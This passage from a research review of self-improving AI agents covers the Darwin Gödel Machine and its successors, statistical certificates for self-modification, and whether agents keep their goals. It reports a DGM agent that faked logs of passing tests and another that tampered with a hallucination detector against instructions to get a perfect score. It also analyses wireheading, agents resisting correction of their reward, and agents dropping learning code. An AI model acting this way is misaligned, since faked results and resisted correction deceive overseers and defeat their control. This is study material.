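| Rule for choosing what to test next | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
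|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scaffold) | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Parent's own score | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| HGM | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Prediction from the edit itself | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

HGM beat the parent's own score in all four cases, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. If the runs are independent, the two differences on Polyglot are about twice their standard errors, and the two on HumanEval+ are less than one standard error.

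The comparison somewhat favors HGM, which may have won partly because it tried more edits. The version based on the parent's score used more than 80% of its attempts on preparatory measurements and then added only 24 agents, while HGM created 144 on Polyglot and 176 on HumanEval+.

The last rule used the same preparatory measurements to train a simple predictor, which combined the parent's score with eight numbers computed from the text of the edit. It tested one of every eight proposals. With 24 new agents, it did at least as well as HGM, though its lead of 1.9 points on HumanEval+ with GPT-4o has an interval from −0.9 to 4.7. Information about the edit seems to help about as much as the history of its lineage.

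Better edits may help even more than better selection. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps HGM's selection rules but gives the editor more evidence, such as an agent's results on two tasks or another agent's attempt at the same task. Liu and colleagues report that it scored 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 93.2% on Polyglot with the same number of edits and tests as HGM. They ran few repetitions, so the exact sizes of its leads over HGM are uncertain, but the 15-point lead on Polyglot is large.

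The same experiments suggest that a high score may reflect skills that help little on other tests. The score of the agent that HGM developed on Polyglot fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro and rose only from 41.7% to 43.3% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench.

### Comparing two improvers

Finding better agents faster doesn't show that later agents are better improvers. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, the agent being improved and the procedure that improves it change together in an ordinary run, so a larger gain may come from either.

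In their example, two agents both score zero, but any improver would raise the first by 10 points and the second by 80. If an early improver happens to work on the first agent and a later one on the second, the later improver looks 70 points better even though the two improvers are equally good.

A swap test avoids this problem. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and budget, then compare the agents the two improvers produce. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 reported a swap test.

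Clade metaproductivity is related to a swap test because both use descendants as evidence. But HGM evaluates each agent's descendants under whatever conditions they arose in, and doesn't give two improvers the same agent to work on.

### Hyperagents

The DGM never changes the procedure o1 uses to turn failures into proposals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues make that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which attempts the tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent is given earlier results and chooses what to change. It can rewrite any of the code, including its own.

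On Polyglot, this made little difference. Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, a gain of 18.3 points, compared with 16.5 for the DGM. Their advantage was much larger outside coding. At predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, hyperagents reached 71%, while the original DGM stayed at zero. When the researchers rewrote the DGM's proposal step by hand for the new tasks, it reached 59%, which was no longer significantly different from the hyperagents' score. An editable meta agent can therefore replace some of the human work of adapting a system to a new domain.

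*Hyperagents* also includes an experiment similar to a swap test. The researchers took meta agents that had developed on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and used them unchanged to build agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 iterations.

| What came from the earlier run | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
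| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The later meta agents were clearly better than the original one at this job. They had acquired general tools, such as a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. This comparison is the best evidence here that a system can improve its ability to improve, because it separates the meta agent from the task agent.

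Less of that ability concerns mathematics than the 62-point gain suggests. The original task agent scored zero because its answers had the wrong format, so part of the gain came from finding the right one. The gain was smaller when a run with a transferred meta agent started from a stronger, human-designed grader. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### How much remains fixed

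Schmidhuber describes Gödel machines as able to modify themselves with no essential limits except those of computability. Hyperagents come close to this in what they can write, because they are written in Python, which can express any computable program, but they are much more limited in what they can replace.

In the main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. A preliminary experiment let the system change that rule. A Gödel machine could also rewrite its language model and its whole search, but only after proving that the change would help. A hyperagent can make any edit to its own code without a proof, and the outer program then tests whether the edit helped.

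As in the DGM, the fixed outer program limits the damage from bad edits. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) uses a similar safeguard. One frozen language model edits both its scaffold and its strategy for editing the scaffold, but it can't change the program that carries out edits to that strategy.

On text-based games of moderate difficulty, Zhou's system gained between 15 and 39 percentage points over its original scaffold. It gained nothing on the hardest game, NLE, where the model rarely made enough progress for its scores to guide any changes. The gains on the moderate games include the effects of ordinary scaffold edits, so they don't show how much the editable strategy contributed.

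An editable improver can still be bad at making improvements. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) measured all the descendants in Hyperagents' coding runs, including the failures. In the median run, the descendants solved an average of 17% of the ten preliminary tasks, and only 5% of the 40 generations did well enough for a full evaluation. Adding a model that predicts an edit's effect raised these figures to 29.5% and 45%.

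### Do the gains compound?

A system that gains five points in each of five rounds has gained 25 points, but its improver may be no better than at the start. Gains compound if each improver helps produce a better one, so that the same effort brings more progress in later rounds. Chen and colleagues would require repeated swap tests in which the advantage of later improvers keeps growing.

None of these systems has passed such a test. In the DGM's main SWE-bench run, the average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. That alone doesn't prove the improver got worse, because a better agent has fewer failures to fix and more correct solutions to break.

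The clearest attempt to show compounding is also from *Hyperagents*. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, this time with an editable meta agent, runs that began with hyperagents from earlier domains reached a median of 64%, compared with 61% for runs that began from scratch. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The earlier experience had given the system a large advantage at 50 iterations but little or none by 200. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues interpret the higher median as support for possible compounding, but acknowledge that they haven't established self-accelerating improvement.

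A scaffold can help less when the model is stronger. Iacob and colleagues combined HGM with hyperagents and ran the search on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. They then tested the best scaffold at higher effort on tasks the search had not used.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra with a standard scaffold | GPT-6 Astra with the evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
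| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% |

The evolved scaffold added 6.2 points at low effort and nothing at high effort. Letting the model reason for longer added 14.2 points without any search. The search had stopped finding better agents well before the end of its run. Better scaffolds were still possible, since the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which also improves its evaluators, reached 82.1% at low effort.

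### AI help in a human laboratory

The DGM and its successors change the code around a language model but not the model itself. An AI company can also train a new model, which may overcome limits like the one that stopped Zhou's system on NLE. Its staff choose research questions, allocate computing power and decide whether a result is worth pursuing. They can stop using a benchmark that has become misleading, which the DGM's outer program can't do.

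In such a laboratory, a model that codes well can help improve AI while people supply much of the judgement. Faster progress there wouldn't show that a coding agent could improve itself at a similar rate if left alone.

Faster progress also would not necessarily compound. If AI help doubles the speed of research and the speed then stays at that level, progress is faster but steady. It would compound if the models produced by this faster research raised the speed to three times the original, and their successors raised it again.

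## Can statistical evidence replace proof?

A system that keeps changes based on their test scores will sometimes keep the wrong ones, since part of every score is luck. Statistical methods can limit how often this happens, but they require extra tests and make the system miss some improvements.

### How much of a score is luck

If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, its score on n tasks has a standard error of

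√(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

This is about 6.5 percentage points for 60 tasks and 3.5 for 200.

Choosing the highest of many scores turns luck into a bias. Suppose a search produces 80 agents, all with a true score of exactly 50%, and tests each on its own 60 tasks. The best of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.43 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about

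50 + 2.43 × 6.5 ≈ 66%.

The search seems to have gained 16 points, but the winner still averages 50% on new tasks. With 200 tasks per agent, the apparent gain would be about 9 points.

Luck on this scale can't explain the DGM's rise from 20% to 50%. If all 80 agents had kept a true success rate of 20%, the best score on 200 tasks would have been about 27%. The effect of a single edit is much harder to measure. The DGM's typical edit fixed 7 of 58 tasks and broke 6, so the net change has a standard error of about √13, or 3.6 tasks. That is about 6 percentage points, far more than the average gain of 1.1.

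*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measured how often a rule that accepts any higher-scoring update makes a mistake. Agents edited their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds, on two sets of questions about texts and one set of programming problems. On 300 separate test tasks, 46% of the accepted updates brought no improvement. The agents still finished an average of 23.6 points above their starting scores, so a few large gains can evidently make up for many small mistakes.

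### Statistical Gödel Machines

The usual remedy for selection luck is to test the winner again on tasks that played no part in choosing it. Wu and colleagues build this into the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. In the latest version of their paper, an attempted rewrite goes through four steps:

1. The system proposes candidates and screens them in any way it likes, using development data.
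2. It fixes the candidate, the present program, the test and the permitted risk of error, α_k, before it collects any new data. Here k is the number of confirmation tests so far, including this one.
3. Both programs attempt the same freshly drawn tasks.
4. The candidate replaces the present program if a result this good would have a probability of at most α_k for a candidate that was no better. Otherwise the present program stays. The system has used up α_k in either case.

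A fixed risk of 5% per test would soon add up. After 20 independent tests of useless changes, the chance of having accepted at least one would be 64%. An SGM instead divides a total risk δ over the whole run, for example by the schedule

α_k = 6δ / (π²k²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests the system runs.

When tasks are scored pass or fail, the certificate can be a count of the candidate's wins. The test ignores tasks that both programs pass or both fail, since they don't favour either. On the rest, a candidate that is no better should win at most half the time on average. The table shows what this requires when δ = 0.05. The last column gives the number of tasks at which an observed gain of 5 percentage points is just enough to pass the test, if the two programs disagree on 20% of tasks.

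| Test | Share of the risk | Wins needed out of 13 disagreements | Tasks needed for a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 11 | 280 |
| 2nd | 0.0076 | 12 | 470 |
| 10th | 0.00030 | 13 | 940 |
| 100th | 0.0000030 | not possible | 1,600 |

The typical DGM edit, with 7 wins and 6 losses, falls far short of this standard. At the DGM's prices, running both agents on 280 new tasks would cost about $3,300. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so a system that used new tasks for each test would run out during the second test.

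### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose that each test, whatever has happened before it, accepts a candidate that is no better with a probability of at most α_k. Then

P(the system ever accepts a change that is not an improvement) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ.

The proof only adds up the tests' risks of error, so the tests don't have to be independent. This matters because each candidate depends on what the system accepted earlier. If the measure of success stays the same and the system installs exactly the program it tested, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true score never falls during the run.

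Keeping each test valid is the difficult part. The system can't choose the candidate after looking at the confirmation tasks or add tasks to a fixed-size test because the result was disappointing. If it wants to check after every task, it needs a different certificate, which works like a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction of it on the candidate at each task. If the candidate is no better, the expected stake never grows, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

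An SGM may also draw tasks repeatedly from one fixed pool, as long as every draw is random. The guarantee then covers only the average score on that pool. A system that gradually memorized the pool could receive valid certificates without improving on any other tasks.

### What the certificates cost

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that learns to classify photographs. In each round, the system trained three copies of its current model at different learning rates and picked the one that did best on development images. It then compared this copy with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool.

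In the first round, the new model was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times, so the system accepted the new model, a gain of 11.9 points. In the second round, the candidate gained 0.4 points on the development images, but it won 401 times and lost 405 times in the confirmation test, so the system kept the current model.

Training took about four hours, and each confirmation test about half a minute. For coding agents the reverse is true, because editing a scaffold is quick and running the agent is slow. The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of a shared budget, since an ordinary test at 5% would have led to the same two decisions. The paper's first version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on another image benchmark, CIFAR-100. The latest version reports a gain of 1.5 points for matched pairs of runs and no longer presents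 it as certified.

The longer runs were simulated. In one simulation, the system chose settings for a program that approximates the area under a curve. A brief screening test alone led to at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs, while the SGM made none. The SGM's final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for screening alone, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. With a stricter accuracy requirement, screening alone also made no harmful changes and reached the same final score as the SGM with less than a third of the evaluations.

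Another simulation shows how many improvements a strict budget can miss, compared with a rule that tests each candidate at 5% and has no shared budget. It ran for 40 rounds, with candidates that helped, harmed or did nothing at known rates.

| Average over 2,000 runs | Large gains, separate tests | Large gains, SGM | Small gains, separate tests | Small gains, SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a false acceptance | 3.95% | 0.15% | 3.95% | 0.15% |
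| Improvements accepted | 5.36 | 5.03 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Improvements not accepted | 12.4 | 12.7 | 16.4 | 17.4 |
| Final gain in utility | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

When the available gains were small, the SGM gave up about three quarters of the progress. Nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes with no effect, which would have done no harm.

A more efficient test would miss fewer improvements. With at most 512 observations, the SGM's first test detected a small improvement 24% of the time and its tenth test 4.6% of the time. The best possible test with the same risk and data would raise these rates to 62% and 15%, so it would still miss most improvements of this size by the tenth test.

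Wu and colleagues prove that if the number of pass-or-fail observations per test has a fixed limit, the number of acceptances is finite with probability 1, so the system eventually stops improving even if good candidates keep arriving. Letting the tests grow can avoid this. Judging by the table of shares, the required size grows slowly, by less than a factor of six between the 1st test and the 100th. But smaller gains increase it faster, since halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks.

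### Looser guarantees

Much of the effort of preventing mistakes goes into preventing harmless ones, so a designer may prefer to tolerate some. *PACE* (2026) limits the risk for each decision but not for the run as a whole. A variant that corrected for repeated testing sometimes missed the only real improvement.

Gao and colleagues propose TRUST, which limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. A system that has already accepted nine updates can take a greater risk with the tenth, because one mistake would be only a tenth of those accepted. Gao and colleagues compared these rules in the experiment described above.

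| Rule | Average final gain | Accepted updates without improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| *PACE* | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| SGM, two versions | 0 and 2.8 points | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The two SGM versions accepted only three updates across all the runs, partly because of the tests they used. One relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the greatest possible variation in scores. With the risk shares above, it needs about 2,800 tasks to confirm an observed gain of 5 points at the first test, compared with 280 for the simple count, but the validation set had only 200.

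TRUST performed much better than its guarantee requires. With the experiment's settings, the theorem guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates lose 10 points or more. Three updates that each lose 9 points would all be within the tolerance, although together they would lower the score by 27 points. The theorem also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing validation tasks, and designers have to guess that limit.

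Testing candidates in batches can also reduce the number of tests. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares a whole batch with the same results for the parent and stops testing as soon as the answer is clear. In six recorded runs in which a small Qwen model rewrote its own instructions, the method decided every round correctly, using an average of 19.4% of the possible tests. The guarantee covers the score each program would get on a fixed list of tasks, not its performance elsewhere.

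Certified gains can add up. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove that the total improvement over a run is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step, with a risk no greater than the sum of the separate risks. Their rule also limits how much an update may change performance on tasks the agent already solves, and it treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss. This creates a ceiling. If the permitted change is 5 points and measurement errors come to 3, an agent with success rate s can gain certified improvements only while

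s < 1 − 0.05s − 0.03,

or up to about 92%. A second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can go further, but the remaining gains are smaller and need larger tests.

### When the set of possible programs keeps growing

A system could reuse the same test tasks safely if there were enough of them that no program it might turn into could get a misleading score. If there are N possible programs, fixed in advance, then with 95% probability every score on n randomly drawn tasks is within

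√(ln(40N) / 2n)

of the true score. For programs of up to 100 bits, an accuracy of 5 points takes about 15,000 tasks. For programs of up to 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters, it takes 1.4 million.

For infinite sets of programs that answer yes or no, the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) takes the place of log N. It is the largest number of examples for which the set contains a program for every possible pattern of answers. If the dimension is at least 150, the programs can perfectly fit some set of 150 examples even when the answers are random, so a perfect fit to those examples is no evidence about new ones.

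A self-improver can lose the ability to learn reliably through changes that each look like progress. Suppose its utility function rewards a good fit to its present examples, plus a bonus for being able to represent more patterns. It can prove from its data that each enlargement of the set of programs it can choose from raises this utility, so even a proof-based machine would accept one after another. Eventually the set is so varied that no fixed number of examples is enough to learn reliably. The proofs are all correct, but a utility function that measured performance on new examples wouldn't justify these changes.

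A self-modifying system keeps the guarantee that enough examples lead to good predictions, whatever the distribution of tasks, if and only if the set of all programs it can reach has finite VC dimension. Capping the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. If a system can become any program, one at a time, each version is a single program with VC dimension 0, but the set of programs it can reach has infinite VC dimension.

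A rule with two gates enforces the condition. The system accepts a rewrite only if

- its error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest measurement error for any permitted program and τ is a chosen margin
- the new version stays within a fixed set whose VC dimension suits the amount of data.

With high probability, each accepted rewrite then lowers the true error by at least τ. An agent that starts with a 50% error rate and uses a margin of 2 percentage points can therefore accept at most 25 rewrites. The rule protects the agent only if the agent can't rewrite the gates, or if any new gates keep the same limit.

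The experimental evidence is modest. In a simulation with 150 training examples and 35% of the answers deliberately reversed, a classifier that kept growing ended with 40.9% errors on new examples. One with both gates ended with 35.0%, about the lowest rate possible with so many reversed answers. But the classifier's degree never exceeded 30, below the cap of 31, so the validation gate alone may explain the lower error rate. Large neural networks also often predict well with far more capacity than this theory allows for their data. A system that loses its guarantee for every possible distribution may still do well on the tasks it is given.

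### What each kind of assurance covers

| | Target theorem | Statistical certificate | Bare score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | Switching has higher expected utility than continuing | The average score is higher on one distribution of tasks, with a stated risk of error | The score was higher on these tasks |
| What it relies on | True axioms and a sound proof system | Valid sampling and an unchanged measure of success | An accurate record of the test |
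| Later rewrites | Included in the utility | Each needs its own test | Not covered |
| New conditions | Covered if the axioms describe them | Not covered without further assumptions | Not covered |

Someone who prefers proof can object that a certificate leaves out what matters most in a self-improving system, which is how an update affects later ones. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which the first update is a real improvement and passes its test, but leaves the agent unable to produce another update that would pass. A target theorem would have to count this loss against the update.

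Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a rewrite raises a coding agent's success rate by 5 points but makes it delete a user's files once in every 10,000 tasks. A test on 280 tasks has less than a 3% chance of encountering the fault. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a deletion. If the fault is in ordinary code, proving that the agent never calls the delete command outside its own folder may take much less work.

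New conditions are a problem even when the agent itself causes them. A better coding agent may attract harder requests, so that the tasks used to certify it no longer represent its work. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that self-evolving agents help to produce the data and evaluators used to judge them. Sengupta's system puts each modification through a statistical gate, but Wu and colleagues note that it has not been proved safe when modifications shift the distribution of tasks. Cai and colleagues can allow for a limited shift by subtracting it from the guaranteed gain, but this requires knowing how large the shift is.

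The empirical reply is that a proof covers more cases because of its axioms, and the axioms about users, tasks and the outside world also have to come from evidence. If a designer estimates from 280 tasks how often a certain kind of bug occurs and uses the estimate as an axiom, the resulting theorem is no more reliable than the estimate and, unlike a statistical certificate, doesn't state the risk of error.

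Researchers could also test for later effects by applying a certificate to a swap test, counting each pair of complete runs as one observation. This is hardly practical for systems as expensive as the DGM. At $22,000 per run, 280 pairs would cost about $12 million. The test may be affordable for small systems with cheap tasks.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends largely on whether the system can undo a mistake. The DGM can, so under a strict error budget it may lose more by missing improvements than it gains by avoiding mistakes. A certificate or a proof is more worthwhile for a machine that can't undo its mistakes. Such a machine can use proofs for rewrites that only make code faster and statistical tests for rewrites that change what the agent does.

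## Does a self-improver keep the goal its designers meant?

A self-improver that uses proofs or statistical tests compares programs by a measure that somebody chose in advance. In a Gödel machine, this measure is the utility function, which the machine could in principle overwrite like the rest of its software. A machine with a difficult goal might then give itself an easier one.

In a list of common questions, Schmidhuber considers the objection that the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function that would give it big rewards in the near future. He answers that it can't, because it must first prove that the change is useful according to its present utility function.

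For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 2 points per step. It could switch to a utility function that awards a million points per step for doing nothing, for a total of a billion points by the new function. But the target theorem uses the present function to score both switching and not switching, and by that function a machine that does nothing earns 0 points instead of 2,000. The theorem is false, so a sound proof system can't prove it.

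The machine may still change its goal if the change is better according to the old goal. For example, it might replace a slow utility formula with a faster one that always ranks actions in the same order, and use the time it saves to earn reward.

This protects the formula that the designers wrote, but no theorem about the machine addresses whether that formula expresses what they wanted.

### Reward without the work

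In Schmidhuber's example, a reward axiom adds 3 points whenever two particular input bits are both 1, whatever caused them to be 1. Suppose the designers want a robot to clean floors, and they connect these bits to a dust sensor in its bin. Cleaning sets off the sensor ten times an hour. The robot can also tap the sensor with its arm and set it off once a second, the sensor's maximum rate. Over eight hours, cleaning earns 240 points and tapping earns 86,400.

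If the axioms describe the arm and the sensor well enough, a Gödel machine can prove that it should tap the sensor. The floor then stays dirty, even though the machine has kept its utility function unchanged.

Schmidhuber describes a similar case, in which a Gödel machine deletes its proof searcher and repeats one action forever. He writes that in certain uninteresting environments, where that action activates the machine's pleasure centre, the machine maximises reward "by becoming dumb". Deleting the proof searcher is then the right decision under the machine's formal goal.

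Such a rewrite may also be unusually easy to justify, as in the lever example, because no later discovery could earn more reward. The machine can therefore need only a short proof to justify exploiting a flaw in the reward, while it may need a very long one to justify a real improvement in cleaning.

### The Simpleton Gambit and the delusion box

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) study agents modelled on AIXI that can change their own code, which the environment can read but not write. They introduce the Simpleton Gambit to test whether such agents would harm themselves. The gambit offers an agent more reward than it could get in any other way, on condition that it gives up the ability to do anything except one default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*), and an agent that maximises utility accepts the offer.

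This is close to Schmidhuber's case of becoming dumb, with the added possibility that the offer is false. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step, the gambit promises 1, and a false offer yields nothing. Accepting has the higher expected value if the agent thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine. If the offer is false, the agent can no longer change its mind. A Gödel machine has some protection because it would need a proof that accepting is better, but that proof depends on axioms about how likely such offers are to be genuine.

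In a companion paper, the same two researchers let agents control what they observe. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, add a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. They compare four agents with different goals:

- **The reward-seeking agent** sets the box to show the maximum reward.
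- **The goal-seeking agent**, whose goal is a certain pattern of observations, has the box produce the pattern.
- **The prediction-seeking agent** earns utility for predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to output something predictable.
- **The knowledge-seeking agent** wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. It mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations that it wrote itself.

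The argument about the first agent takes a few lines. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most

P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1.

The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). With r̄ = 0.6, that is about 71%.

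None of these agents changes its utility function, so a rule against changing it would make no difference. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box either.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. In a simplified case, the only possible change turns the reward-seeking agent into a simpleton that always gets zero reward. An agent that has set the box to the maximum gets a reward of 1 per step as long as its code stays intact, and nothing else affects its reward. It therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument about a special case, though they expect it to hold more widely.

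They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for a general AI. It avoids the box because it has no use for illusions, but it also has no particular reason to do a job such as cleaning a floor. Designers who want a specific job done would still have to express it in the utility function.

### When a rational agent keeps its goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Everitt, Filan and colleagues including Hutter, directly addresses changes to an agent's goal. At each step in the paper's model, the agent chooses an action in the world and, without restriction, the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The paper judges the results by the agent's first utility function, which it assumes expresses what the designers want.

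Whether the agent changes its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. They distinguish three types:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how the change will affect its actions.

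Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose it has 100 games left and expects to win 60, but would win only 5 if it no longer cared about the result. With one point per win, the three types of agent would calculate as follows.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to a constant 1 |
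|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent switches. Everitt and colleagues prove that setting utility to its maximum is always an optimal policy for such an agent. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch by accident, much as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant if their design assumes that actions never affect the agent itself, as the standard models do.

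The realistic agent keeps its goal. The theorem states that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function. The proof considers one policy change at a time. Suppose a possible successor would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the bad response would lower the successor's expected utility below that of the present policy, and an optimal agent would not choose it.

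Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent has no reason to change its utility function if it makes only changes that strictly increase value. The newer theorem drops this requirement. A realistic agent may change itself even when doing so makes no difference to value, but it will make only harmless changes. The designers don't have to forbid self-modification, so the agent can still adopt faster code.

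A rational agent keeps its goal if it can foresee how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function. A Gödel machine judges changes this way by definition, because its target theorem uses its present utility function. Foreseeing the effects is harder, because the machine has to prove things about its successor's behaviour and runs into the Löbian obstacle.

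Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological, because they measure performance by the same function the agent maximises. They state that their theorem doesn't cover an agent that reprograms the chessboard to report wins it hasn't earned. That agent would keep its goal but change its evidence, as with the delusion box. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, concludes that this kind of problem, often called wireheading, remains unsolved for rational self-improving machines above a certain capacity. His conclusion is compatible with the theorem, because wireheading doesn't require any change to the utility function.

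### Agents that are slightly less than perfect

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) argues that an agent that sometimes chooses a slightly worse action may deteriorate exponentially by modifying itself. An inaccurate model of the world also reduces the agent's utility, but that loss doesn't grow exponentially.

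With discounting, a small imperfection can become a large one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one's. An agent can then expect a total of at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that it accepts any action whose value is within 0.01 of the best.

Now the agent considers a change to its code that would destroy all its reward from 66 steps ahead. Today that loss counts for at most 10 × 0.9^66, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may accept the change. If it couldn't modify itself, it would reach step 66 with its old standards and reject the same loss, which would then count for up to 10. Self-modification lets the agent commit its future self to a large loss that looks small now only because it is discounted.

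A Gödel machine with a sound proof system wouldn't accept this change, because it must prove that a rewrite is at least as good as waiting before making it. Today's self-editing coding agents don't have this protection. They choose their edits imperfectly and can't predict most of the effects.

### What if the first goal was wrong?

The same property that stops a realistic agent from adopting a bogus goal also stops it from accepting a correction. If the designers of the cleaning robot notice the tapping and want to change the reward, the robot will compare the two futures using its present utility function, which gives it 240 points per working day with the correction and 86,400 without it. Everitt and colleagues state that such an agent will resist changes of this kind.

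Self-modification raises two further problems. Some designs let an agent learn its utility function gradually from people, but a realistic agent would want to stop learning and keep its current function. Agents also need to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they are good. Some methods for doing this lower expected utility in the short run, so a realistic agent may remove them from its code.

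A designer could avoid some of these problems by giving the agent a utility function that refers to the state of the world instead of the agent's inputs. Schmidhuber's framework allows this, because his utility function can depend on the environment as well as the machine's memory. Hibbard proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment, so that false observations don't count as success. The cleaning robot would then need a formal definition of a clean floor and reliable ways to infer whether the floor meets it. It would have no incentive to tap the sensor, but it would protect any mistake in the definition along with the rest of its goal.

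### A perfect score without a fix

The DGM has no utility function of this kind, and its agents don't choose the tests that determine their scores. However, a side experiment used a measure that the agents could interfere with.

Sakana AI reports that an agent sometimes faked the use of a tool. For example, it wrote a log that showed unit tests running and passing, although it had never run them. The log became part of the language model's input, and the agent then treated it as evidence that its code was correct.

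Zhang and colleagues wrote a function to detect such false claims and asked the DGM to improve the resulting score, which had a maximum of 2. In a run of 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 through real improvements to how it used its tools. Another scored 2.0 without fixing the fault, by interfering with the detection despite an explicit instruction to leave it alone. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

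A search that returned the highest-scoring agent would have returned the wrong one. The statistical methods for confirming improvements would not have helped, because the score of 2.0 wasn't luck. The agent would probably have scored just as well on new tasks with the same detector.

The researchers discovered the problem by reading the agent's changes in the archive, which records every change and its ancestry. They also isolated the agents, supervised the runs and strictly limited web access. These safeguards worked here, but reading the changes was practical because there were few agents and the researchers knew which fault to look for. Sakana AI warns that optimising only for a benchmark could produce systems too complicated for people to oversee.

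Zhang and colleagues also find the experiment encouraging, because if a system can remove one of its own faults, researchers could aim self-improvement at safety as well as coding ability. The agent that scored 1.67 supports this, since it reduced the fault without a hand-written solution. The agent that scored 2.0 shows the main difficulty, which is that a safety goal also needs a measure, and an agent that finds a flaw in that measure may appear safer than one that has really improved. Keeping the detector out of the agent's reach would have prevented this case, but an agent could still have found some other behaviour that the detector misjudged.

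### Evaluators that change with the agents

One response to a flawed measure is to improve it during the search, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does. It is named after the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Iacob and colleagues argue that when the measure stays fixed, a self-improving system may reach the top of the scale, exploit a judge's biases or hack its reward. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test.

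Their system keeps task agents and evaluators in the same editable code. An evaluator is an AI agent that judges the task agents' work, for example by reviewing papers. The search runs in stretches called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the task agents, so the standard doesn't move.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, called the anchor.
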